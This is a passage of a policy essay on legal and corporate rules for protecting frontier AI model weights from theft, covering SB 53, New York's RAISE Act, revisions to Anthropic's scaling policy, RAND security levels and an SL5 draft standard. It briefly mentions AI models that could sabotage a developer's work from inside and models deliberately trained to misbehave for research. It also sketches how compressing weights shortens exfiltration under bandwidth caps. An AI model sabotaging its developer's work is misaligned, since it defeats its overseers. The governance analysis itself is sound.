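That clause doesn't specify how good the practices must be. The legislature's findings mention that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but the law doesn't make this a duty. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that an earlier draft of the law was similarly weaker than SB 1047, because it required developers only to disclose whether they could shut a model down, while SB 1047 would have required them to keep that ability.

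SB 53 is also self-referential, because it measures a developer against its own published plan. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". A company that promises hardware limits on its servers but installs them late has failed to comply, even though its weights may be much safer than those of a company that promises little and delivers it. Developers therefore have a reason to write modest plans. They can also change a plan that proves too demanding, provided they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

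The published plans may still help victims bring negligence claims, because SB 53 leaves the general law of negligence in place. A victim's lawyer could use the plans to show what several developers consider necessary, much as Hand used the tows behind the breakwater. The lawyer might find little there, however, because developers are allowed to redact what they must to protect their cybersecurity and trade secrets.

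New York followed the same path within a single law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required reasonable safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and safeguards, according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group preferred this version to California's law because it would give the public "recourse against companies that fail to protect" them. After pressure from the technology industry, according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it.

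In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The Eleventh Circuit had made much the same complaint about the FTC's order. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendments of March 2026 brought the act close to California's, with a published framework at its centre. The legislature could have answered Hochul's complaint by specifying the protections instead. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

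| Law | What it asks of security | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Reasonable protections that fit the risk | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53 | Publish a plan and follow it | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Reasonable protections | $10 million, then $30 million | Amended before it took effect |
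| RAISE Act as amended | Publish a plan, much as in California | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

New York is already preparing to enforce its act. Its new oversight office opened a registration portal for large developers on 10 November 2026, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports. A week later the state's attorney general announced an AI unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

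The amended act could still become stricter than California's because it gives broad rulemaking power to the Department of Financial Services, which houses the oversight office. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports that the governor said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". If the department made rules specifying which controls must protect the weights, New York would have a fixed-level standard.

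Both laws treat the theft of weights as a reportable incident only if it leads to death, bodily injury, or harm from one of the catastrophes they define. If a spy agency steals a developer's best model, the developer does not have to tell either state under that provision until such harm occurs. Courts and competitors will therefore learn little from these reports about which defences fail.

### Promises pegged to competitors

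Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes some of the same ideas. Version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, contains three commitments that depend on what competitors do. Two apply only to "highly capable" models, which are broadly those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that contribute enough to research to make AI progress about twice as fast.

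If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or loses its lead. If competitors have such models or will soon, and strong evidence shows that all of them can make strong arguments of this kind, Anthropic promises to "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors" and to delay if necessary.

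The third commitment, "general upleveling", also covers less capable models. It applies when strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost. Anthropic then promises only "a significant effort to meet or exceed that performance standard" and won't necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

Anthropic justifies this approach as a response to a collective action problem, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do. In earlier versions of the policy, it promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other companies did. It now argues that society cares about the total risk from all developers. It says that if one developer paused to build better protections while the rest carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the developer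 that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field.

This argument has some force for weight security, because a state can steal a similar model from a less protected competitor. A promise to match others may also reassure a competitor that it won't fall behind by investing first. The argument is weaker for a company whose model is clearly better than the rest, because a thief has no equal substitute. Anthropic's first commitment partly reflects this, although it applies only at the very high threshold for highly capable models.

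Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that under its old policy Anthropic began with strong future protections, which it could weaken if others did not keep up. It now begins with weaker ones and strengthens them only if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also moved security at RAND's SL4, which is meant to stop most state operations, from its own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry. The old commitments were already less firm than many readers assumed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the policy had always said Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

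Developers that promise to match each other's security can all still spend too little on it. Suppose that two developers make this promise and each would lose $2,000 million from a theft of its weights. In the earlier model, each would spend $216 million on protecting them, so both would already be keeping their promise. If one stood to lose $10,000 million instead, it would spend $607 million and the other would have to match it. This is an improvement, but the amount still depends on what a theft would cost the first developer, and it is far below the $2,136 million that would be best for society.

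The wording of Anthropic's commitments adds to the problem. The promise to match strong competitors applies only if *all* of the relevant competitors have strong protections, so one careless competitor voids it. In a close race where some developers are careful and others are not, which seems the most likely case, only the upleveling promise remains. Its cost condition may exclude some of the measures that matter most. A company that designs its own data centres could build in hardware limits for much less than a tenant in someone else's building, and the tenant could say that the costs are not comparable. The promise to match an "overall" posture also lets a company offset weaker protection of its weights with better safeguards elsewhere.

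All three commitments depend on knowing what competitors do. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgment. A court looking for an industry custom has the same difficulty, but Anthropic has the further problem that it decides for itself whether the evidence obliges it to spend more. SB 53 probably does not help, because its fine for breaking a plan applies to the separate framework that Anthropic keeps to comply with the law.

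In its policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its current ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. Williams and Freund note that it has not lowered any existing protection, and they praise the upleveling promise as support for a "race to the top". But they worry that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will use the new policy as an excuse to weaken their own without adding comparable transparency. They also think that if collective action really is the obstacle, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation. Anthropic itself says its recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all frontier developers and decided whose safety arguments were good enough.

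## Fixed security levels

Anthropic's promises to match its competitors require little if those competitors do little. A fixed security level avoids this weakness, but someone has to choose the level and decide what counts as reaching it. Frontier developers have mostly done both for themselves, so their record shows how well they keep to a fixed level once it becomes expensive to meet.

### Controls or attackers

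A developer can keep following a list of controls after the controls have stopped working. Suppose a rule caps the data leaving the servers that hold a model's weights at 10 megabits per second, and the weights take up two terabytes. Copying them out would take about 18 days, which would give the developer a fair chance of noticing. A thief who first compresses the weights, storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16, would get a slightly worse model in less than five days. The developer would still be complying with the rule but would have much less time to notice the theft.

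If the rule instead required the developer to stop criminal syndicates, the duty would tighten as soon as syndicates learned this technique. The developer would have to lower the cap or detect theft faster, and nobody would need to amend the rule.

Definitions based on attackers can age too, especially if they describe attackers by their techniques. The ASL-3 security standard in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) excludes from its scope "a small number (~10)" of non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from zero-days. But in *Security* (2025), a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart noted that somebody had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day in Linux. As AI makes such flaws easier to find, more groups will fit the description. Anthropic could then exempt far more than ten groups or defend against attackers it had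 meant to exclude, and the wording gives some support to both readings. Drafters can reduce this problem by specifying who the attackers are, such as organised criminals, rather than how they work.

A list of security measures has the advantage that an auditor can check it. The auditor can find out whether two people approved each access to the weights, but can't directly observe whether a syndicate would fail to steal them. Hired testers can try to break in, but even if they fail, a syndicate might succeed.

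Anthropic has moved steadily away from listing specific controls. In October 2024 it rewrote its ASL-3 requirements to specify results more than particular safeguards. It now calls lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and prefers to state what argument a developer should be able to make and which attackers the argument should cover. It concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good protection. Unless an outsider judges the argument, a level defined this way is not very different from a promise of reasonable care.

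### What SL3 and SL4 change in practice

ASL-3 is the best-documented attempt at something close to RAND's SL3, although it protects less well against insiders. Anthropic reported adding more than 100 controls to reach it. An employee who needs the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. A hacker who steals one engineer's password therefore needs a second employee's help, or a way around the approval software.

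Company devices run only approved programs, which blocks much ordinary malware. Changes to the code that handles weights or security need cryptographic signatures, and some need extra reviewers. Anthropic's non-binding list of plans from October 2024 also included decoy model weights, searches of its offices for listening devices, and several clearance levels for staff (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic considered its limits on outbound data the most experimental of these measures. To set them, it had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. But it called the first version preliminary, and a company that serves the public can't set the limit so low that it blocks answers to its customers.

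Most of this work inconveniences researchers without changing how the company operates. SL4's isolated storage and hardware limits change more. An intruder who takes over the software can't lift a limit that hardware enforces. Researchers can no longer copy the weights to whichever connected machine suits an experiment, and they need tools for studying a model from outside the isolated system. A company that waits until a model needs SL4 to build those tools will probably have to choose between stopping research and leaving the weights underprotected.

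### The SL5 Task Force's draft

No developer can yet buy SL5 ready-made, so the fullest account of it is a plan. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, brings together security staff from AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. That may be too late, because *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the web page of the project's host, the Institute for Security and Technology, predicts that on the default path AI will automate AI research before anyone achieves SL5.

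The task force published its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. The draft starts from RAND's most capable class of attacker and derives controls from it. The controls are additions to NIST SP 800-53, an existing US government catalogue, so that organisations already using it can see what is new. This version concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips.

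The developer's research network would have no connection to the outside world. Within it, the weights would stay in "weight enclaves", which would run only tested and signed code and have physical connections too slow for anyone to steal a model quickly. Each enclave would have to fit inside a single facility. Anything too large for the permitted connection would have to travel between enclaves on encrypted disks, which could rule out training one model across several sites. The draft tentatively suggests training with couriers carrying updates between sites once a day.

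Buildings would follow parts of the US rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence, including shielding against stray radio signals. The chips that run the model would decrypt the weights only inside themselves, so someone who controlled the surrounding computer would see nothing useful. Current chips fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, depends on the main processor to isolate its memory, and commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Chip designers need years to add such features, so Thiergart and colleagues urge AI developers to approach them early.

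Staff would fall into five sensitivity levels. Those in the top two would have their references interviewed, and people who use the most protected systems would be intensively monitored. Only people at the highest level could enter the protected areas without an escort, and they would have to work in pairs.

Thiergart and colleagues say in the draft that they do not yet know whether private vetting can be good enough, whether anyone can reliably screen training data for hidden attacks, or whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand attacks by the most capable states.

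The draft has two further gaps as a rule meant to prevent underinvestment. It covers models that pass capability thresholds "designated by the organization", so the developer decides which models need SL5. It also lets the developer's own security chief or site manager certify a secure facility, which a government official would normally do. A regulator could adopt the technical requirements but would need to give both decisions to someone outside the developer.

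### What the companies have promised

In practice, a company's required security level rises when testing shows that its model can do something sufficiently dangerous. The 2023 White House commitment instead covered unreleased weights based on how powerful the model was overall.

Anthropic promises to maintain at least ASL-3 protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It aims to stop attackers including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and states whose broad attacks do not single out Anthropic. Anthropic also sets two higher thresholds at which it thinks the whole industry needs security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". A model crosses the first if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and the second if it can automate the work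 of top research teams. Anthropic does not promise to reach SL4 at either threshold. For the weapons threshold, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For the automated research threshold, it promises ambitious security research projects and comprehensive logs of its AI development, which AI systems will search for threats.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework applies a "High" security standard to models with capabilities such as helping novices make known biological or chemical weapons. AI Lab Watch, a site that compares developers' safety policies, objected that the standard does not identify the attackers it should stop and is too vague to tell whether OpenAI meets it. The site thought the standard's themes sounded like SL2 or slightly better. OpenAI left a stricter "Critical" standard for later. A model can trigger that standard by letting OpenAI make a generation's worth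 of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for months.

Google DeepMind was more specific. In the version AI Lab Watch reviewed, it listed security levels from about SL2 to about SL4, with the highest for models that can do AI research with almost no human involvement. But these were only recommendations, and it had no arrangement for showing outsiders that it had followed them.

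Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 made a weaker commitment. If a model could uniquely enable one of the catastrophes Meta had defined, the company would stop development and protect the model against theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Meta did not specify which class of attacker the protections had to stop. The commercial condition also allows underinvestment again, because a company can easily judge a precaution impracticable if it costs the company more than it saves.

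These policies also differ in what happens if rivals are less careful. OpenAI must justify lowering its safeguards, while Google DeepMind can wait for others before adopting its own. OpenAI may lower its safeguards after another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if it rigorously confirms this, finds that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announces the change and remains more protective than the other developer. OpenAI would struggle to confirm honestly that a rival's security was worse, because companies keep their security secret. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

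| Policy | What triggers the level | Attackers to stop | Effect of weaker rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise, 2026 | Help for people with basic training in making chemical or biological weapons | Non-state groups, ordinary employees, untargeted state attacks | None |
| Anthropic's recommendation, 2026 | Replacing scarce weapons experts, or automating top research teams | Well-resourced groups, including states in the case of research | Anthropic doesn't promise to meet it alone |
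| OpenAI's High standard, 2025 | Help for novices in making known weapons, among others | Not stated | May lower safeguards under four conditions |
| Google DeepMind's recommendations, 2025 | A separate level for each dangerous capability | Those matching SL2 to SL4 | Adoption may depend on them |
| Meta's framework, 2025 | Uniquely enabling a defined catastrophe | Not stated | No explicit clause, but a rival's similar model could mean Meta's is not unique |

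### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, uses both kinds of definition. Its security commitment requires each signatory to write a "Security Goal" naming the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers the signatory expects, and it must reflect the current and expected capabilities of the signatory's models. A signatory therefore can't leave out criminals or its own staff, but it has more freedom to decide whether to include states.

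An appendix lists protections that signatories should adopt: keeping a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, encrypting stored weights, protecting weights while a model is running, checking the backgrounds of people who could get access, and bringing in outside security reviewers. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. This makes the list less likely to go out of date, but an auditor then has to judge whether the substitute is as good.

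The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense because a thief gains little from stealing a model that is worse than a free one. However, the comparison has to cover dangerous specialities as well as general ability. Otherwise the commitment could exempt a specialised model for designing pathogens, as the White House commitment could.

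The Code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and for the physical infrastructure behind them. Companies can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance another way.

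The duties began to apply in August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, order a provider to reduce risks and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike California's penalty of up to $1 million per violation, the maximum fine rises with the company's turnover. But the Commission would first have to establish that the security was inadequate, and the Act does not define adequate security as SL3 or SL4.

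### How Anthropic changed its insider rule

ASL-3 became binding in practice when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Eight days earlier, the company had narrowed the standard in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. ASL-3 had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covers, but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic described this in its public changelog as a minor revision to a footnote.

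How minor it was depends on the definition of a "sophisticated" insider. The footnote includes anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access, so an ordinary engineer with the right permissions qualifies. If the company's August 2026 risk report uses the term in the same way, its stated protections fall short of SL3, which covers such insiders.

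Anthropic argued that the weapons risk, one of the two dangers that triggered ASL-3, came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a way of talking a model out of its restrictions, than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so they hardly changed the risk. The other danger was models able to do an entry-level researcher's job. Anthropic mainly feared that these models would sabotage its work from inside, which doesn't require stealing the weights.

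AI Lab Watch called the exception dubious. An outside hacker can often take over an employee's account, so a company vulnerable to many of its insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders. The two-person approval rule partly addresses this, since one stolen account should not be enough. The site also presumed Anthropic changed the standard because it could not meet the old one in time. The timing is consistent with that explanation but does not prove it.

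The reasons also apply better to some models than to others. ASL-3 had to cover every model from the first dangerous threshold up to the next, and a thief gains more from stealing an automated researcher than from stealing a model that barely helps a novice.

A fixed security level has little force if the people working towards it disagree about what it requires, and even people inside Anthropic disagreed about ASL-3. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of the policy, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some thought the aim was to protect against technical staff with authorised access, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, and he thinks Anthropic probably met it even without its limits on outbound data.

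### Are a cloud provider's staff insiders?

Anthropic runs its models in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, some of which develop competing models. Under ASL-3, Anthropic commits to protecting its models from corporate espionage teams. Habryka (2025) argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered such a team to take Claude's weights, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its policy, unless it counted its partners' staff as insiders.

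Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied that the company applied ASL-3 without exception everywhere it deployed its models, including the cloud. He later told Habryka that the May 2025 amendment dealt with the concern. Karnofsky also thought the amendment put the scenario out of scope, and pointed to a US government definition of insiders that seemed to support him.

Habryka had asked several people with security experience, and none had read "insider" that way. He estimated that the broader reading covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access, and later explained that he had been thinking only of people who did. He considered partner employees who had only physical access to the machines to be among the attackers Anthropic had to stop, and he believed it was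 well protected against them.

The remaining factual disagreement was about hardware. One participant cited Amazon's Nitro system, which gives Amazon's operators no way to read customers' data and which the security firm NCC Group had reviewed. Habryka thought a competent team with physical access to the machine could still extract the weights, but he estimated only about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

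Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders. But unless the policy states whose employees count as insiders, each side can reasonably claim the text supports it. A rule should define insiders by employer as well as by access, and distinguish permission to use the weights from the ability to reach the machine that holds them.

### From commitments to recommendations

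Version 2.2 also made a much more demanding promise. Once Anthropic's models could dramatically accelerate AI progress, the company would need at least ASL-4 security, which "would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries". It believed it could achieve the required safeguards with enough investment and planning. Nine months later, version 3.0 moved this level of protection into its recommendations for the industry.

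Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. He thought the company could not plausibly secure the weights against states in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. He opposed doing either unilaterally because he expected other developers to treat the pause as an opportunity.

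He also thought the promise was distorting Anthropic's judgement. If the company declared that a model had crossed the threshold, it would have to slow down or stop, which would do it great harm and, he believed, bring the public little benefit. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were not yet that capable, or that the safeguards were on track, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. The same problem applies to any security level triggered by a developer's own test of its model, because the developer bears the burden of a positive result while much of the benefit goes to others.

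Critics accepted parts of this account but not the outcome. Habryka had long considered the security promises unrealistic. AI Lab Watch had predicted that companies would probably abandon their plans, and had seen no sign that Anthropic would be ready for state attackers by 2027. Zvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version leaves almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, since Anthropic promises to make a good argument and "They decide what is a good argument." Williams and Freund preferred an honest policy to one that Anthropic would not follow, but thought the company could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals.

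The recommended level may be too low. Anthropic wants the weights of a model that automates the work of top research teams to be safe even from attackers backed by top-tier states, and thinks this would probably take something like SL4. But SL4 is not meant to stop those states' top-priority operations, and stealing such a model would probably be a top-priority operation. Thiergart and colleagues treat a company approaching automated AI research as a primary reason to build SL5.

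Anthropic has twice weakened a promise about protections it did not yet have, once just before the promise took effect and once when the deadline seemed to be approaching. It has not lowered the protections already in place. This is only one company, and its public log makes its changes unusually easy to follow. But the pattern is what one would expect, because keeping an existing control costs relatively little, while building the next level costs a great deal and mostly benefits outsiders.

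### Cost, government help and box-ticking

Karnofsky objects to state-proof security mainly because it would slow companies down. AI Lab Watch, which wants SL5, agrees that a company adopting it alone would become less competitive. Thiergart adds that AI companies would lose a prohibitive amount of productivity if they split information among staff as strictly as US intelligence agencies do, and that few engineers want to move to a data centre in the desert.

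These are good reasons to doubt that a company will adopt SL5 voluntarily, but weaker reasons to oppose a legal requirement, because a law would also slow a developer's domestic competitors, though not its foreign ones. The burden also depends on what the model is for. An isolated network is very awkward for a product with millions of users, but Thiergart and colleagues expect the most advanced models to provide more of their value through research inside the company. Preparing for SL5 also costs less than operating at it. A rule could require developers to build suitable facilities now and postpone the decision to disconnect them until a model crosses a threshold. Governments could pay for part of this, and Thiergart suggests cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules for companies that reach a high security level.

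Thiergart expects SL5 to need coordination between industry and government, but not SL4 or anything below it. For example, the draft standard's vetting programme is meant to be the strongest a private company can run, but companies have no access to intelligence files on their applicants. She considers the government's own clearance process too slow for AI companies, which also depend heavily on foreign staff. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to close the gaps. Until something like it exists, a law requiring SL5 would require more than companies can achieve alone, but this does not excuse a developer from reaching SL3.

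Some evidence supports the complaint about box-ticking. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard anticipated that 5–10% of employees would work on security. In May 2025 the company reported 5.2%, counting "security-adjacent" roles, and considered the commitment fulfilled. That percentage is little help in judging whether a thief would succeed. Karnofsky warns more generally that people who find a safety requirement unreasonable may satisfy its letter and neglect its purpose. He worries that ASL-3 drew effort towards a few prominent measures, especially limits on outbound data, and away from the many small repairs that make a company harder to attack in general. But he credits it with building up Anthropic's security team, and thinks the outbound limits were a reasonable bet.

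Defining the level by attackers makes this harder, because a developer with a full set of controls still fails if testers acting as a criminal syndicate can steal the weights. At SL3, a company can hire people with roughly the right skills to run the test. At SL4 and above, the only people with the skills to imitate a leading state's attack probably work for such a state, so a developer may need the government's help even to test whether it has reached the level.

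## Drafting an own-assets rule for model weights

A developer already knows how it guards its own secrets, and an own-assets rule uses that knowledge. By contrast, the developer may need a government's help to find out whether it could stop a state's hackers. How much the rule achieves depends on six drafting choices: the benchmark asset, the measure of protection, the weights it covers, the floor, the treatment of levelling down and the date of the next review. The 2023 White House commitment leaves most of these open. Its benchmark is loose, and it neither bars levelling down nor sets a review date.

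### The benchmark asset

The simplest clause lets the developer choose which of its secrets is the benchmark. The developer knows what it owns, and no outsider has to see a list of its secrets. But the developer will save money by choosing one it barely guards. If the clause doesn't require the choice in advance, the developer can wait until after a theft and pick whichever secret had the weakest protection. Requiring the benchmark to be the "most valuable" secret helps only a little, because companies rarely put a price on secrets they don't intend to sell.

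A drafter can avoid this by naming a class of assets.

| Class | What speaks for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic secrets | The same rivals and states want them | They leak through conversation, and some stay valuable for only weeks |
| Software signing keys | Companies guard them closely, because a thief could use them to pass off malicious software as genuine | They are tiny and staff use them rarely, so few of the same controls suit weights |
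| Customer data | Like weights, it is large, in constant use and often on rented servers | Many employees and systems need it, so copies spread |
| Unreleased financial results | Insider-trading law gives companies a reason to limit who sees them | The secret expires on publication, and the likely thieves are traders, not spies |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that affect how hard a research secret is to protect: its size and complexity, how many people need it, where it exists, and how much outsiders can infer from watching the product. These properties also help in choosing a benchmark, because a comparison is most useful when the two assets are similar in these respects. Customer data is the closest match to weights by these criteria, but companies don't always guard it well. LabMD, for example, failed to protect its patients' data.

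The opposite approach compares the weights with whatever the developer protects best. This avoids arguments about value, but the results can be absurd. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work that run on Amazon's clouds for secret and top-secret information. Every user needs a security clearance and has to work from an accredited network. If Claude Gov were the benchmark, Anthropic would have to protect its commercial models in the same way and could hardly sell them to the public. Similarly, a company that keeps an old formula in a sealed vault would have to seal away its model weights too, and could not run the model.

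A workable compromise is to list several classes of asset and, for each route of attack, require the weights to be protected as well as the best-protected asset on the list. The signing keys might set the level against hackers, and the financial results might set it against curious employees. The combined benchmark could be stricter than the protection of any single asset, but it stops a company from offsetting lax staff vetting with a good firewall. The list should leave out archives that nobody uses and assets whose protection a government prescribes.

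### What "at least as well" measures

A rule that compares spending on model weights with spending on a company's other assets is easy to write but hard to apply. Suppose a company spends $5 million a year guarding a signing key stored in two devices. The same sum spread over 10,000 servers that run a model comes to $500 a server. The company also has to divide the cost of guards and security staff who protect both assets, and it can choose a split that makes the two totals match.

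A rule can't simply require the same controls for both assets, because many controls for a small, rarely used secret don't work for weights. Companies typically keep their most important keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a key on request and never reveals it. To sign a software update, an engineer sends the module a short digest of the update and gets back a signature. Two officers can approve every use because there may be only a few a day.

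Such a key might take up 512 bytes, while two terabytes of weights are about four billion times as large. A model needs its weights for every word it generates, so thousands of chips may have to process the decrypted weights around the clock while customers wait for answers. Two officers can't approve every customer's question, though they can approve an engineer's request to copy the weights.

In 2024 RAND recommended developing devices similar to hardware security modules for AI. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) describe one in *AI Security Priorities*, a "secure weight module" that would store the weights and do all the computation inside a tamper-resistant case. Existing modules contain fairly simple cryptographic chips, but this one would have to enclose what is effectively a full AI processor, which they consider substantially harder. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance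 against states will take 18 months to four years to develop, and the complete module is probably several years from production. Even a perfect case would not stop distillation, which requires only the model's answers. Cryptographers spent decades making the operations of key-storage devices provably safe, and nobody has done the equivalent work for AI models.

Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory and isolates the processing from the rest of the machine, is already available. But even its most advanced deployments depend on dozens of components, and Gekker and colleagues warn that compromising any one of them can expose the weights. According to *CloakLM* (2026), someone with physical access can still recover readable weights from a chip's memory by probing the hardware.

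Some controls that suit weights are useless for keys. Capping outbound data at 10 megabits per second would slow the theft of weights to days or weeks, but a thief could still copy out a 512-byte key in less than a millisecond.

Resistance to attack is therefore the best measure, because it means the same thing for both assets. If a criminal syndicate couldn't steal the signing keys, it must not be able to steal the weights either, and the developer can decide which controls achieve this. But resistance is hard to test, especially against state attackers.

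Two assets that resist attack equally well can also differ in their chance of theft, because attackers may target one more often. Suppose each attempt on either asset has a 5% chance of success, and attackers try for the keys twice a year and the weights 20 times. The chance of at least one success in a year is about 10% for the keys and 64% for the weights. Without a floor, an own-assets comparison therefore protects the weights less as attackers' preference for them grows.

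### The weights the rule covers

The 2023 commitment covers only unreleased weights of models above a certain frontier. A drafter who bases a rule on release status should at least state how it treats internal models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) defines internal use to include unreleased models and released models that have more capability, wider access or fewer safeguards inside the company. Developers usually run their best models internally for weeks or months before the public sees them. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026.

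These models often work on "privileged tasks", the term *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) uses for work such as generating training data and maintaining the systems that build the next model. Someone who steals one may therefore get a model that can automate research as well as chat.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* (Bearman, 2026) proposes "differential security" for the models a company uses internally. The company would first list all of these models, including altered versions of public ones. An automated process would then pick out those that need a full evaluation and risk assessment. Any model that posed more risk than the company's leading public model would get stronger protection by default, enough to stop attackers in RAND's OC4 category, which includes many foreign intelligence agencies.

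The inventory matters because companies may never test some of these models for dangerous abilities. Safety researchers use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safeguards, and "model organisms", which they deliberately train to misbehave. Developers also make versions that help security professionals with hacking, and some fine-tune a model on dangerous material to learn the worst it could do. If a company tests only models it plans to release, these may never trigger a higher security level. OpenAI's framework does require additional safeguards for some models during development, whether or not it releases them. But as Bearman points out, this applies only if a model has reached the framework's Critical threshold or OpenAI expects it to.

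Bearman's case for stronger protection is better for some of these models than for others. Delaney and colleagues think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder, so the case has to depend on what the thief gains. Thieves gain little extra from a helpful-only version, since they can strip the safeguards from an ordinary model with relatively few training examples. They gain more from a version with extra training in hacking, because they might be unable to repeat that training themselves.

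Bearman's threshold also moves when a company releases a stronger model. An older internal model may then no longer be riskier than the leading public one, even though it is just as dangerous as before. A company that releases nothing has no public model to compare against. A drafter can keep the inventory and the default but tie coverage to a fixed level of danger. RAND suggests a similar default, which would apply the security measures to potentially risky models until someone has assessed them.

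Old copies need the same attention. During training, developers save snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints. A late checkpoint can be nearly as capable as the finished model and may lack its safety training. According to Gekker and colleagues, most current work on confidential computing protects models that are answering questions rather than training systems, which is where checkpoints accumulate. Retired products also leave copies behind. Anthropic's report lists 19 Claude models, going back to Claude 1, and some of the company's older commercial models still need its stronger protections. A clause that covered only a developer's "current" or "most advanced" model would miss them. The simplest way to comply is often to delete copies that nobody needs.

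Copies outside the company are the easiest to overlook. *CloakLM* explains that weights change constantly during training and stay on tightly controlled machines, but finished weights sit for long periods on chips that belong to someone else. Other customers of the same cloud provider, or someone tapping the connections between chips, may be able to reach them. If the rule covered only weights "in the developer's possession", a developer could escape it by renting servers. The developer should be responsible for every copy, wherever it is, and its contracts should impose the same duty on hosts and contractors.

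Contractors can be a weak point even when they hold no weights. In April 2026, according to Bearman, an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. Using a model is not the same as copying its weights, but a contractor with deeper access could have exposed the weights too.

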